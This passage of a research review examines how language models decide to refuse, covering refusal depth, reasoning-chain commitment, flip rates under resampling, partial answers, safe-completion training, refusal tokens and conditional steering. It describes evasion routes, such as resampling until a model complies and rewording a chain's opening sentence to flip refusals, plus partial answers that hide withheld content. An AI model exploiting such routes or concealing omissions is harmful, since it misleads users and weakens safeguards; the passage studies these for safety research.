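Real models are less predictable than this. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before safety training and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. At that level, training still pushes later tokens considerably. But much of that push only teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another, so the explanation may hold in a weaker form.

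Later methods try to make refusal possible at any point in a reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal, which extended the effect of safety training to later tokens. Lyu and colleagues also train on recoveries throughout the reply, choosing the passages from which the model is currently least likely to recover. Ordinary safety training raises p₀ but may leave pₜ low after an unusual beginning. Recovery training raises pₜ there too, so the model can still refuse further into the reply.

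*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the depth of safety training by how much it lowers the probability of each token in an unsafe reply. At positions 20 to 100, ordinary training lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3, and staged training lowered it by 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, each token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and 8,100 times less likely with staged training. But a model can be very unlikely to write one particular unsafe reply and still comply, for example by using different wording.

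Models may already have some of the ability to stop midway through a harmful reply. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs of recognising harm get stronger as the reply goes on, but they hardly affect the next token. If the software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, the signs become easy to read and the model is more likely to refuse. This requires no further training.

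### Where reasoning models refuse

A reasoning model could settle on refusing or complying before, during or after its chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models on 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For the comparison below, they added 500 borderline prompts to get more varied results. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers for each chain.

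An automated grader scored the answers from 0 (flat refusal) to 1 (full compliance) without seeing the chains. The team compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation of the five scores that share a chain. If the chain made no difference, the two values should be similar.

| Model | Mean score | Spread for a prompt | Spread for a fixed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
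| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread falls in every model when the chain is fixed, but part of the fall is arithmetic. If the chain had no influence, and one of the 25 answers complied fully while the others refused, the spread over all 25 would be 0.196. Four of the five chains would have a spread of 0 and the fifth would have 0.4, so the average for a fixed chain would be 0.08, which is 59% lower even though the chain had no influence. The falls of 38% to 49% in the first three models are therefore weak evidence on their own.

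GPT-OSS-20B's fall of 93% is too large for this explanation. Individual prompts also provide stronger evidence for the DeepSeek models. On one prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's five chains led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the ten answers written after each chain all got the same score. This pattern would almost never occur by chance if the chains had no influence.

GPT-OSS-20B's spread for a whole prompt is low because the model refused most of these requests every time, which leaves little uncertainty for any chain to remove. Its 0.003 means that once the chain is complete, whether the model refuses or complies is almost always settled. This is not very surprising, since a chain can end by stating that the model must refuse, as one of the paper's examples does.

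Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the chain of thought the outcome became fixed by cutting the chain after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and having the model write the rest ten times from each cut. For each of two models, they sampled 32 prompts from those where different chains led to different outcomes but each chain consistently led to the same outcome. On such prompts the outcome must become fixed within the chain, so the results do not show how often this happens on ordinary prompts.

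In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the spread disappeared near the start, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually along the whole chain. The individual GPT-OSS-20B chains that the paper shows also tend to change gradually, which suggests that the gradual decline isn't just the result of averaging many sudden drops at different places.

The difference may come from training. The DeepSeek model is distilled, meaning it learned from text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its developers document no separate safety training. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning, including training to reason about safety rules. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may copy the form of deliberation without its function. But the two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distillation.

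### One opening sentence

The team then tested how much the first sentence of the chain matters. They took opening sentences that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written for the same prompt, and had the model continue 15 times from each. They also gave the sentences to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had not written them. These are the average scores for five similar openings to one clearly harmful request:

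| Opening | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Openings A and E word the same request slightly differently, but the Llama model refused every time after A and complied almost fully after E. Five other prompts gave similar results. For one of these prompts, two openings led to scores of 0.00 in both models, while two others led to 0.60 and 0.77 in the Llama model and 1.00 in the Qwen model.

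The openings differed only slightly in wording. Nearly all those that led to consistent refusals mentioned that someone was making the request, while most of those that led to compliance presented it as the model's own task. The two models may react alike because both learned from DeepSeek-R1, although Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test this.

The middle scores are averages over refusals and compliant answers, rather than signs of partial compliance. After opening C, the Qwen model's scores averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.50, which is about as large as it can be for that average. The 15 answers must therefore have been mostly full refusals and full compliance. For this opening, the first sentence had not determined whether the model would refuse or comply.

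One weakness of the experiment is that all the scores come from a single automated grader, GPT-OSS-20B, which was also one of the four models in the main comparison. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores were distributed much like those of another grader, GPT-4o-mini. Grading errors could make it hard to tell a score of 0.6 from one of 0.8, but they are unlikely to make 15 refusals score as 15 full answers.

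### Commitment before the answer appears

A model may favour an answer well before it writes it down. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this with questions that have only two possible answers. In the main task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write five lines about whether the sum of four numbers is even, with the verdict in the last line. At every token before the verdict, the team computed

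δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

where P is the probability of a fixed set of phrases that state the answer, if they came next. They count the model as committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% to 12%, provided that the other answer never takes the lead again before the verdict. The lead time is the number of tokens between that point and the first token that reveals the answer.

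In three differently worded versions of the task, the model committed to its answer an average of 17 to 20 tokens before giving it, and the answer appeared after 41 to 54 tokens. In another task, the model had to say whether one sum was larger than another. It committed 31 tokens before the answer, which appeared after 37, so it had typically committed within the first few words. Its accuracy on this task was 84%, and it also committed early to eight of its wrong answers, by 19 tokens on average. In a stricter repeat of the experiment, the model still committed before answering, but by fewer tokens.

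δ shows which answer the model would give if it had to answer now, whereas resampling estimates pₜ, which shows where the model will end up if it keeps writing. In the even-or-odd task, the model got every question right, so nearly every resampled continuation would probably have reached the correct answer, even from the first token. The commitment some 25 to 35 tokens in therefore marks when the model had worked out the answer, not when the outcome stopped depending on chance.

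Finite-answer tasks are a limited guide to refusal. A borderline request may have no correct response for the model to reach by reasoning, whereas a sum is even or odd whatever the model writes. Refusals also come in many wordings, and a partial answer is neither a refusal nor full compliance. One could still compute δ from typical phrases of refusal and compliance at each point in a chain, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this, and they used only greedy decoding. When they steered the model's activations to shift δ, the final answer rarely changed, so even a clear preference may not control the outcome.

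*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies refusal more directly. It trains a linear classifier to predict refusals from a model's activations and applies it throughout the chain of thought. In some reasoning models, the predicted refusal stays high for most of the chain, about as high as in models that do refuse. It then drops abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer, and the model complies.

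The drop may not show when the model decides, because the classifier may be responding to the model's recognition of harm, which an earlier section found to be only partly connected to refusal. If the drop does mark the decision, the model decides at the very end, which conflicts with the early collapse in the distilled Llama model. If resampling from the middle of such a chain led to compliance nearly every time, the outcome would have been settled long before the drop.

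### Does longer reasoning settle borderline cases?

Reasoning could make different runs agree on a borderline case, or it could move the random choice from the answer to the chain of thought. Answers that vary little once the chain is fixed are consistent with either possibility. A model that opens with "Sorry" half the time and a model that writes a chain leading to refusal half the time both have a refusal rate of 50%, though the second gives the user a longer justification for its answer.

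A simple model shows what makes the difference. Suppose each reasoning step adds an amount to a running score, and the model refuses if the total is positive after n steps. Each amount has an average of μ, which depends on the request, and independent random variation with a standard deviation of σ. When n is large, the probability of refusing is approximately

Φ(√n · μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a request that leans slightly towards refusal, with μ/σ = 0.1, the probability is 69% after 25 steps, 84% after 100 and 98% after 400. Longer reasoning therefore makes the switch steeper, in proportion to √n. For a request exactly at the midpoint, μ is 0 and the probability stays at 50% however long the chain is. Requests near the midpoint take the longest to settle, as with Buridan's ass, and halving μ quadruples the number of steps needed.

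If the later steps only follow the first one, the formula does not apply. The first sentence then determines the total, and the refusal rate is the same after 400 steps as after one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B behaved much like this on the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected. GPT-OSS-20B's gradual narrowing fits accumulating evidence better, but it does not prove that the evidence came from the request. A chain that drifts at random and then stays where it ends up would also narrow gradually.

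The spread for a whole prompt would distinguish the two, because longer reasoning should reduce it if the steps add real evidence. GPT-OSS-20B has the lowest spread of the four models, but it also refuses the most and was trained differently from the others. A fair test would run one model on the same borderline requests with short and long chains of reasoning, and compare how often separate runs agree. On prompts where the opening sentence fixes the outcome, longer chains should not increase agreement.

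## How often do answers flip or land in between, and where do partial answers come from?

The simplest way to check whether a model behaves consistently on a prompt is to send the prompt again. The October 2026 revision of Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), which makes 70,080 replies in all. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer (limited information with caveats or warnings) or compliance.

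A prompt flips if its 20 labels are not all the same. The stability index is the share of labels that match the most common one. A prompt with 14 refusals and 6 partial answers has an index of 0.7, and Larsen calls any prompt below 0.8 unstable.

| Model | Flips, all 20 settings | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 | Mean index | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.965 | 6.7% |
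| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.944 | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.938 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.938 | 12.0% |

The figures for a single temperature are based on five replies per prompt, so they would be lower than the figures for all 20 settings even if temperature had no effect. In every model, flips were more common at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, as we would expect from temperature's effect on token probabilities. A tester who took only one reply per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B would get the majority label for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

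### What a flip rate measures

The flip rate rises with the number of samples per prompt. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of getting the other label, the prompt has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of flipping in 20 samples and a 63% chance in 100. If every prompt were like this, the flip rate would be about the same as Gemma's, even though the model would behave the same way 99 times out of 100.

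The models were more divided than in the 1% scenario, where a prompt that flips has on average 1.1 odd labels out of 20. Across the four models, the mean stability index was 0.946 and the flip rate was 24.9%, so the prompts that flipped had on average (1 − 0.946)/0.249, or 22%, odd labels, which is more than four out of 20. About 10% of all prompts had at least five odd labels, and another 15% had between one and four.

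Most of these flips were between a partial answer and either refusal or compliance. Larsen also scored the replies with only two labels. The flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals, and to 17.8% when they counted as compliance. So 13.5% of prompts varied only between refusals and partial answers, and 7.1% varied only between partial answers and compliance. The remaining 4.3% of prompts, averaged over the models, received both a refusal and full compliance from the same model.

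Some flips come from the judge. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models as well, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Most replies were refusals, so judges who assigned labels at random, in their usual proportions, would still agree 71% of the time. Cohen's κ measures how much of the remaining gap the judges close:

κ = (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

The judges disagree most about replies that aren't clear refusals. Both judges chose the same label for 91% of the replies that at least one of them called a refusal, compared with 39% for partial answers and 41% for compliance. When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models dropped from 26.8% to 17.5%. Discarding disputed replies also discards replies that really are borderline, so the judges didn't necessarily cause the difference.

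The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at the default temperature of 1 and sometimes labelled identical texts differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 wrote the same reply five times to 154 prompts, and the judge's labels differed for nine of them (5.8%). If that rate held for all 876 prompts, judge noise would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama, the labels differed for only one of 643 prompts with identical replies.

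Across all temperatures, two labels for the same Qwen 2.5 text differed 3.6% of the time. If labelling errors at that rate were spread evenly, they would make 31% of prompts appear to flip over 20 labels. That is more than the 26.3% in the table, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of ambiguous replies. The same calculation gives only 4% for Llama, so Llama's flip rate is much better evidence of the model's behaviour than Qwen 2.5's is.

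### Requests on which models waver

Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword. The 112 copyright requests had a mean index of 0.57, and 89% of them were unstable. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable, and their mean index was 0.99. Requests about hacking and misinformation fell in between, with about a fifth unstable.

One explanation is that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a protected text is harmful. This fits the earlier result that inconsistent labels make a switch more gradual. Another explanation is that a small model often hasn't memorized a song or a chapter well enough to reproduce it, so it might write a summary or a garbled passage instead. A judge could label that output as partial even if the cause was poor memorization rather than refusal.

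The topic figures are rough. Only 15 prompts concern self-harm, so even if 18% of all such prompts were unstable, a sample of that size would contain none about one time in 20. The figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation work out to about 132 unstable prompts in total, but the study reports at most 125 for any one model, so some prompts may count under more than one topic.

Larsen warns that users can exploit flips by asking again until the model complies. In 13% of the combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 replies complied. For the median combination in this group, a user would need two attempts on average, which means the model complied about half the time. For many of these prompts, then, the model answered at least as often as it refused.

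### Larger and newer models

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sampled replies from six much larger models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. Jordan then took the prompts each model had refused, except for an openly harmful group, and sent them to that model four more times. In 399 of the 4,518 combinations of model and prompt retested this way, or 9%, the new replies included at least one refusal and at least one reply that wasn't.

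The number of such prompts ranged from 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 30 for Claude Opus 5 and 105 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even 144 is only 2% of the prompts outside the harmful group. But the method misses many flips, because it resampled only prompts that the model had refused the first time. A prompt that the model refuses 20% of the time has a 20% chance of being resampled and then a 59% chance of a mixed result, so the method finds it only 12% of the time.

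Jordan also collected 60 questions near Opus 5's refusal boundary that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. They ask for a negative opinion of a real institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Over ten direct attempts per question, Opus 5 complied 29% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% and Claude Opus 4.8 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 26 of the questions every time and the other 34 on average 27% of the time. The models' refusal boundaries differ, but these averages don't show how many questions each model answers on some attempts and refuses on others.

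A control test in *RefusalBench* gives clearer evidence that a model's answers to the same prompt can flip. Each of 19 models received 15 biology prompts that any model ought to refuse, five times each at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times. Eleven others had refusal totals that are not multiples of five, such as 72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 for Qwen3 Next, so each must have received different labels across the five repeats of at least one prompt. The phrase-matching program that assigned the labels sometimes misses hedged refusals, so a few of these differences may be labelling errors. Four of the seven models that always refused were Claude models, whose refusals came from a filter outside the network.

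In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.1 Chat to score an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. A compliant answer was a number, which made it easy to distinguish from a refusal. The model refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, and otherwise gave a score, on average about 17. It also gave both kinds of reply at temperature 0. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused in 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times on the web and never through the API, so the software and instructions around a model can determine whether it refuses.

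*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also found flips at temperature 0. Depending on the model, only 12% to 58% of replies were identical across runs with greedy decoding, and the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. If these flip rates compare two runs at a time, five runs would show up to 2.5 times as many flips, or roughly 2.5% to 11%, which is close to the 5% to 12% in Larsen's study. Changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out, and the paper's main measure of harm moved by at most 0.06. A test's average can therefore be reliable even when its verdicts on single prompts change between runs.

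Stable averages can also hide the effect of temperature. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts up to 100 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and two small models. For three of the four, the overall failure rate hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. A higher temperature makes failures more likely on prompts that a model usually refuses and refusals more likely on prompts that it usually answers, so the overall rate can stay the same while the response to each prompt becomes less predictable.

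In the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. But Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, and at temperature 0 GPT-OSS-20B wrote gibberish 6.1% of the time and harmful text only 1.3% of the time. The drop may therefore have little to do with refusal.

### Forms and shares of partial answers

Partial answers can take other forms besides leaving out dangerous steps. In Ai2's taxonomy of noncompliance, a good reply to "When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*?" corrects the false premise. If a question is missing details, the model can ask for them or cover several possible meanings. If the question is a matter of taste, it can summarise different views. The mildest form is an ordinary answer with a warning that it may contain errors.

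In Larsen's study, 14.4% of Gemma's replies and 6.5% of Qwen 3's were partial answers. In *RefusalBench*, which tests 19 models on requests for help with protein design, 15.8% of replies were partial answers, 52.8% were full compliance and 29.1% were direct refusals. Half of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the riskiest prompts but gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them. *RefusalBench* calls this pattern "hedge but help", and refusal rates alone would not reveal it.

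Partial answers were more common on the benign prompts (18.0%) than on the riskiest ones (13.5%). One reason is that models refused more of the risky prompts outright, which left fewer replies that could be partial. But caution can't easily explain why partial answers to benign prompts were so common.

### Where partial answers come from

Developers can train a model to give partial answers as a separate behaviour with its own probability. Repeated samples of the same prompt then tend to withhold the same things. A reasoning model may also plan a limited answer in its chain of thought before it starts the reply. For the pyrotechnics question that o3 answered in full, GPT-5's reasoning included a plan to give general safety information without specific numbers. The clearest evidence that this training produces partial answers is a comparison between two models that differ only in whether their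 training rewarded such answers.

A model can give a partial answer because it consistently answers one part of a request and refuses another. Suppose a user asks how a pin tumbler lock works and how to open a neighbour's lock without a trace, and the model answers only the first question. A tester can send each question separately and repeatedly. If the model always answers the first and always refuses the second, that difference explains the partial answer. If it refuses each question half the time, and independently, the combined request should get a full answer in 25% of samples, a full refusal in 25% and a partial answer in 50%. Some of those partial answers would refuse the harmless question and answer the other.

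A refused request often has a safe part that is easy to find. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time, so a model could usually respond to the original request with an explanation instead of a refusal.

A reply can also change course partway through. The model may begin to describe how to open the lock and then apologise, or begin with an apology and then start giving instructions. If a tester cuts such a reply at successive points and resamples the rest, as in the previous section, the probability of refusing changes sharply partway through the text. If the model had planned a partial answer, most resampled continuations would follow that plan from early on.

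Software outside the model can also produce what looks like a partial answer by stopping a reply that has already begun. This was rare in *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can simulate environments in text. The provider refused 3,696 requests across four Claude models, and only 24 of those refusals left any partial text. A tester can recognise these cases by the refusal notice that the provider's software returns.

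Sometimes a model gives only part of an answer because it can't do more. When Ai2's researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a diagram of the human nervous system, it wrote a description without mentioning that it couldn't draw. A tester can distinguish inability from caution by asking for something equally difficult but harmless. If a model garbles an out-of-copyright poem as badly as a recent song, the problem is its memory.

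Grading can also create partial answers, because it divides a continuous range of helpfulness into labels. In Larsen's study, one judge labelled 7.4% of the replies partial, and the other labelled 11.3% of the same replies partial. Definitions also differ between studies. Asked the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give the numbers, pointed to the relevant standards and offered a circuit template without values. OpenAI presents this reply as a good example of its new training, but under Jordan's rules, an offer of a different task is a refusal. *RefusalBench* has a separate class called indirect refusal for replies that redirect the user or answer a narrower version of the task.

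Graders could test whether the partial-answer label reflects a separate behaviour by scoring how much of the request each reply fulfils on a fine scale. If partial answers are a separate behaviour, their scores should cluster between those of refusals and full answers. If the grader creates the category, the scores should spread evenly across the scale, and shifting the cut-off slightly would change the share of partial answers. The three labels in Larsen's study can't distinguish these cases.

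### Training on the content of the reply

OpenAI's safe-completion training, published in August 2025, is the best-documented attempt to train partial answers deliberately. It bases the reward on what the reply contains, whereas the older method based it on whether the model had correctly decided to comply or refuse. The model therefore no longer needs to make a yes-or-no decision about the request.

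Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI first give a reasoning model a prompt and the written safety rules for the prompt's subject, and have it choose among a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe examples. They then train a new model on the remaining examples to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so it has to recall the rules.

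In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two reward models produce a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, and the reward is their product. The safety score is lower for more severe violations, so a minor or doubtful violation reduces the reward less than a severe one.

A simple model shows how this can replace a switch with a gradual change. Let d be the amount of detail in a reply, from 0 to 1, and let x be the hazard of the request. Suppose, with invented formulas, that

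h = (1 + 2d)/3 and s = 1 − 2xd,

where s is 0 if the second formula gives a negative number. A refusal with alternatives, d = 0, then has a helpfulness of one third and is completely safe. Setting the derivative of h · s with respect to d to zero gives the best amount of detail:

d = (1 − x)/(4x), or d = 1 if x is below 0.2.

The best reply gives all the detail up to x = 0.2, 58% of it at x = 0.3, 25% at x = 0.5, and none at x = 1. This ideal amount changes continuously, so the model can follow it without choosing at random between full detail and none. Its replies are still discrete texts, so in practice the detail would shrink in small steps. Under a yes-or-no rule, the ideal amount would jump from all to none at a single hazard level, and a continuous policy could only approximate the jump by choosing at random between the two near that level.

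To test safe-completions, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which it trained with safe-completions. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies per prompt.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, safer and slightly more helpful. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, because the model offered warnings and alternatives where the comparison model only refused. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

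Human reviewers saw pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activities. They did not know which model wrote each reply, and used their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's rules.

| Comparison | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe-completion vs refusal training | 90% vs 87% | 53% vs 30% |
| Released models: GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | 90% vs 85% | 56% vs 32% |

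The unsafe replies that remained were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled experiment is better evidence for the method than the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because those models also differ in design, data and general ability. The experiment showed modest gains in safety. On the biological prompts, the two versions were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. On malicious prompts about illegal activities, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

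A second objection is that the reward multiplies the two scores, so a model can increase its reward by giving up some safety for more helpfulness. A fully safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.6 earns 0.6, but a reply with a helpfulness score of 0.75 and a safety score of 0.9 earns 0.675. In the simple model above, the best reply at x = 0.5 has a safety score of only 0.75. A strict safety requirement would prevent this trade, but it would bring back a sharp boundary, this time between permitted and forbidden content.

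Partial answers can also be unsafe themselves, and Uppaal and colleagues' grader rated many high-level answers as unsafe. The reward also scores each reply separately, so a user might combine several limited answers that each scored well into something dangerous.

Safe-completion training does not seem to have ended flips. OpenAI introduced the method for the GPT-5 family, but in Jordan's screening, GPT-5 mini still gave mixed replies to 75 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest prompts with mixed replies.

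### How people rate partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how users react to different kinds of refusal. They asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight replies each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. For each query, participants were asked to imagine having either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people.

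The table shows how the ratings differed from those for a full answer, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
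| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

On every measure, the penalty for a partial answer was less than half the penalty for a flat refusal. Explaining a refusal made it seem much more transparent but only slightly more helpful.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the kind of reply matters far more than the user's motive. The motive made almost no difference on average, but it affected how people reacted to partial answers. Partial answers scored 0.76 points lower for helpfulness than full answers when the motive was harmless, and 2.08 points lower when it was malicious. A user with a specific harmful plan may need the details that a partial answer leaves out, which matter little to someone who wants general information.

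The partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and did not state that anything had been left out. Zheng and colleagues write that such a reply creates an illusion of compliance. Participants rated the chatbot's compliance only 1.34 points lower for a partial answer than for a full one, compared with 4.18 points lower for a flat refusal, so many may not have noticed that it was withholding something. They also rated partial answers about as transparent as refusals with an explanation. The good ratings may therefore depend partly on concealment, and a partial answer that states its limits, like GPT-5's on pyrotechnics, might score lower.

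The queries were also on mild subjects, such as balanced diets, vaccines and film dialogue, where a general answer is often good enough. Participants were acting out a motive and could not ask a follow-up question, the point at which a vague answer would become frustrating. The results provide little evidence about people who urgently need a specific answer, or about how much harm partial answers prevent.

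Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they used this kind of partial answer less often than other kinds of refusal. The reward models that developers use in training may be one reason, since several of them ranked it lowest. In the reinforcement-learning formula from the section on learned switches, with β = 0.1, lowering a behaviour's reward by 0.5 makes it about 150 times less likely relative to its rival. A model trained on such rewards would almost never give partial answers, even if users preferred them and the model had often given them before training.

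## Can a separate filter or threshold make the switch clean?

Training sets a probability of refusing, which still has to pass through 50% somewhere between the requests a model answers and those it refuses. A developer who wants one of two definite outcomes can leave the network smooth and add a discontinuous step that compares a score s(x) with a threshold θ:

refuse if s(x) > θ, otherwise answer.

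Greedy decoding already applies a threshold when it chooses between "Sorry" and "Basic", but that threshold is fixed at equal probability. With a separate threshold, the developer can choose which score to use and where to set the cut-off.

### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on demonstrations in which every refusal starts with a refusal token and every other reply starts with a response token. The model learns to write one of these tokens first and then a matching reply. At run time, the software reads the probability p of the refusal token and inserts that token if p exceeds a threshold T. The operator can change T without retraining the model.

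If the only alternative is the response token, p > T when the log-odds exceed ln(T/(1 − T)). On a logistic curve with k = 10 and its midpoint at 0.5, lowering T from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the switch from x = 0.5 to x = 0.28. With k = 100, the same change moves it only to x = 0.478. Adjusting the threshold is therefore useful only if the learned switch is fairly gradual.

The test used Ai2's noncompliance questions, 1,000 that a model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. When the software sampled the token in the usual way, the model wrongly refused 13.3% of the questions it should answer. With a threshold of T = 0.1, it wrongly refused 22.8%. Correct refusals also rose, for example from 90.7% to 95.0% on incomplete questions. The F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, hardly changed (0.940 and 0.938). Like steering and system prompts, a lower threshold made the model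 refuse more without making it better at telling the two groups apart.

Separate tokens for five kinds of refusal gave finer control. Jain and colleagues set T = 0.1 only for requests that treat the model as a person and for questions without a definite answer. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for the first type and from 85.6% to 93.6% for the second, while wrong refusals rose from 11.6% to 11.9%.

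Starting a reply with a refusal or response token doesn't guarantee that the rest will match. With ordinary sampling, 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the single refusal token answered the question anyway, often after a disclaimer, and 46 of the 323 that began with the response token refused. A threshold removes the random draw of the first token, but the software still samples the rest of the reply.

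### Conditional steering

Ordinary steering raises refusals of harmful and harmless prompts alike. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add the refusal direction v to the activations h only when a score passes a threshold:

h′ = h + g·α·v, with g = 1 if sim(h, c) > θ and g = 0 otherwise.

Here α is the steering strength, and sim measures how closely h lines up with a condition vector c. The method has three steps.

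1. Record the average activations for 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and take the main direction of variation between them as c.
2. Search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the two groups. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was *below* 0.048.
3. Check each new prompt against that rule, and add v for the whole reply if the prompt meets it.

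*C-ΔΘ* (2026), a later paper that used the method as a baseline, runs the check only while the model processes the prompt, so the gate cannot react to anything the model writes afterwards.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows refusal rates without and with conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
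| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

The gate clearly separates the two groups. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so the test provides little evidence about requests near the threshold.

The final choice is also still random with the gate. Suppose a prompt right at the threshold has a 10% chance of refusal, and steering adds 4 to the log-odds of refusal. The chance of refusal then jumps from 10% to 86% as the score crosses θ, without passing through 50%, but the model still answers about one time in seven when steering is applied.

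### Classifiers and fallback models

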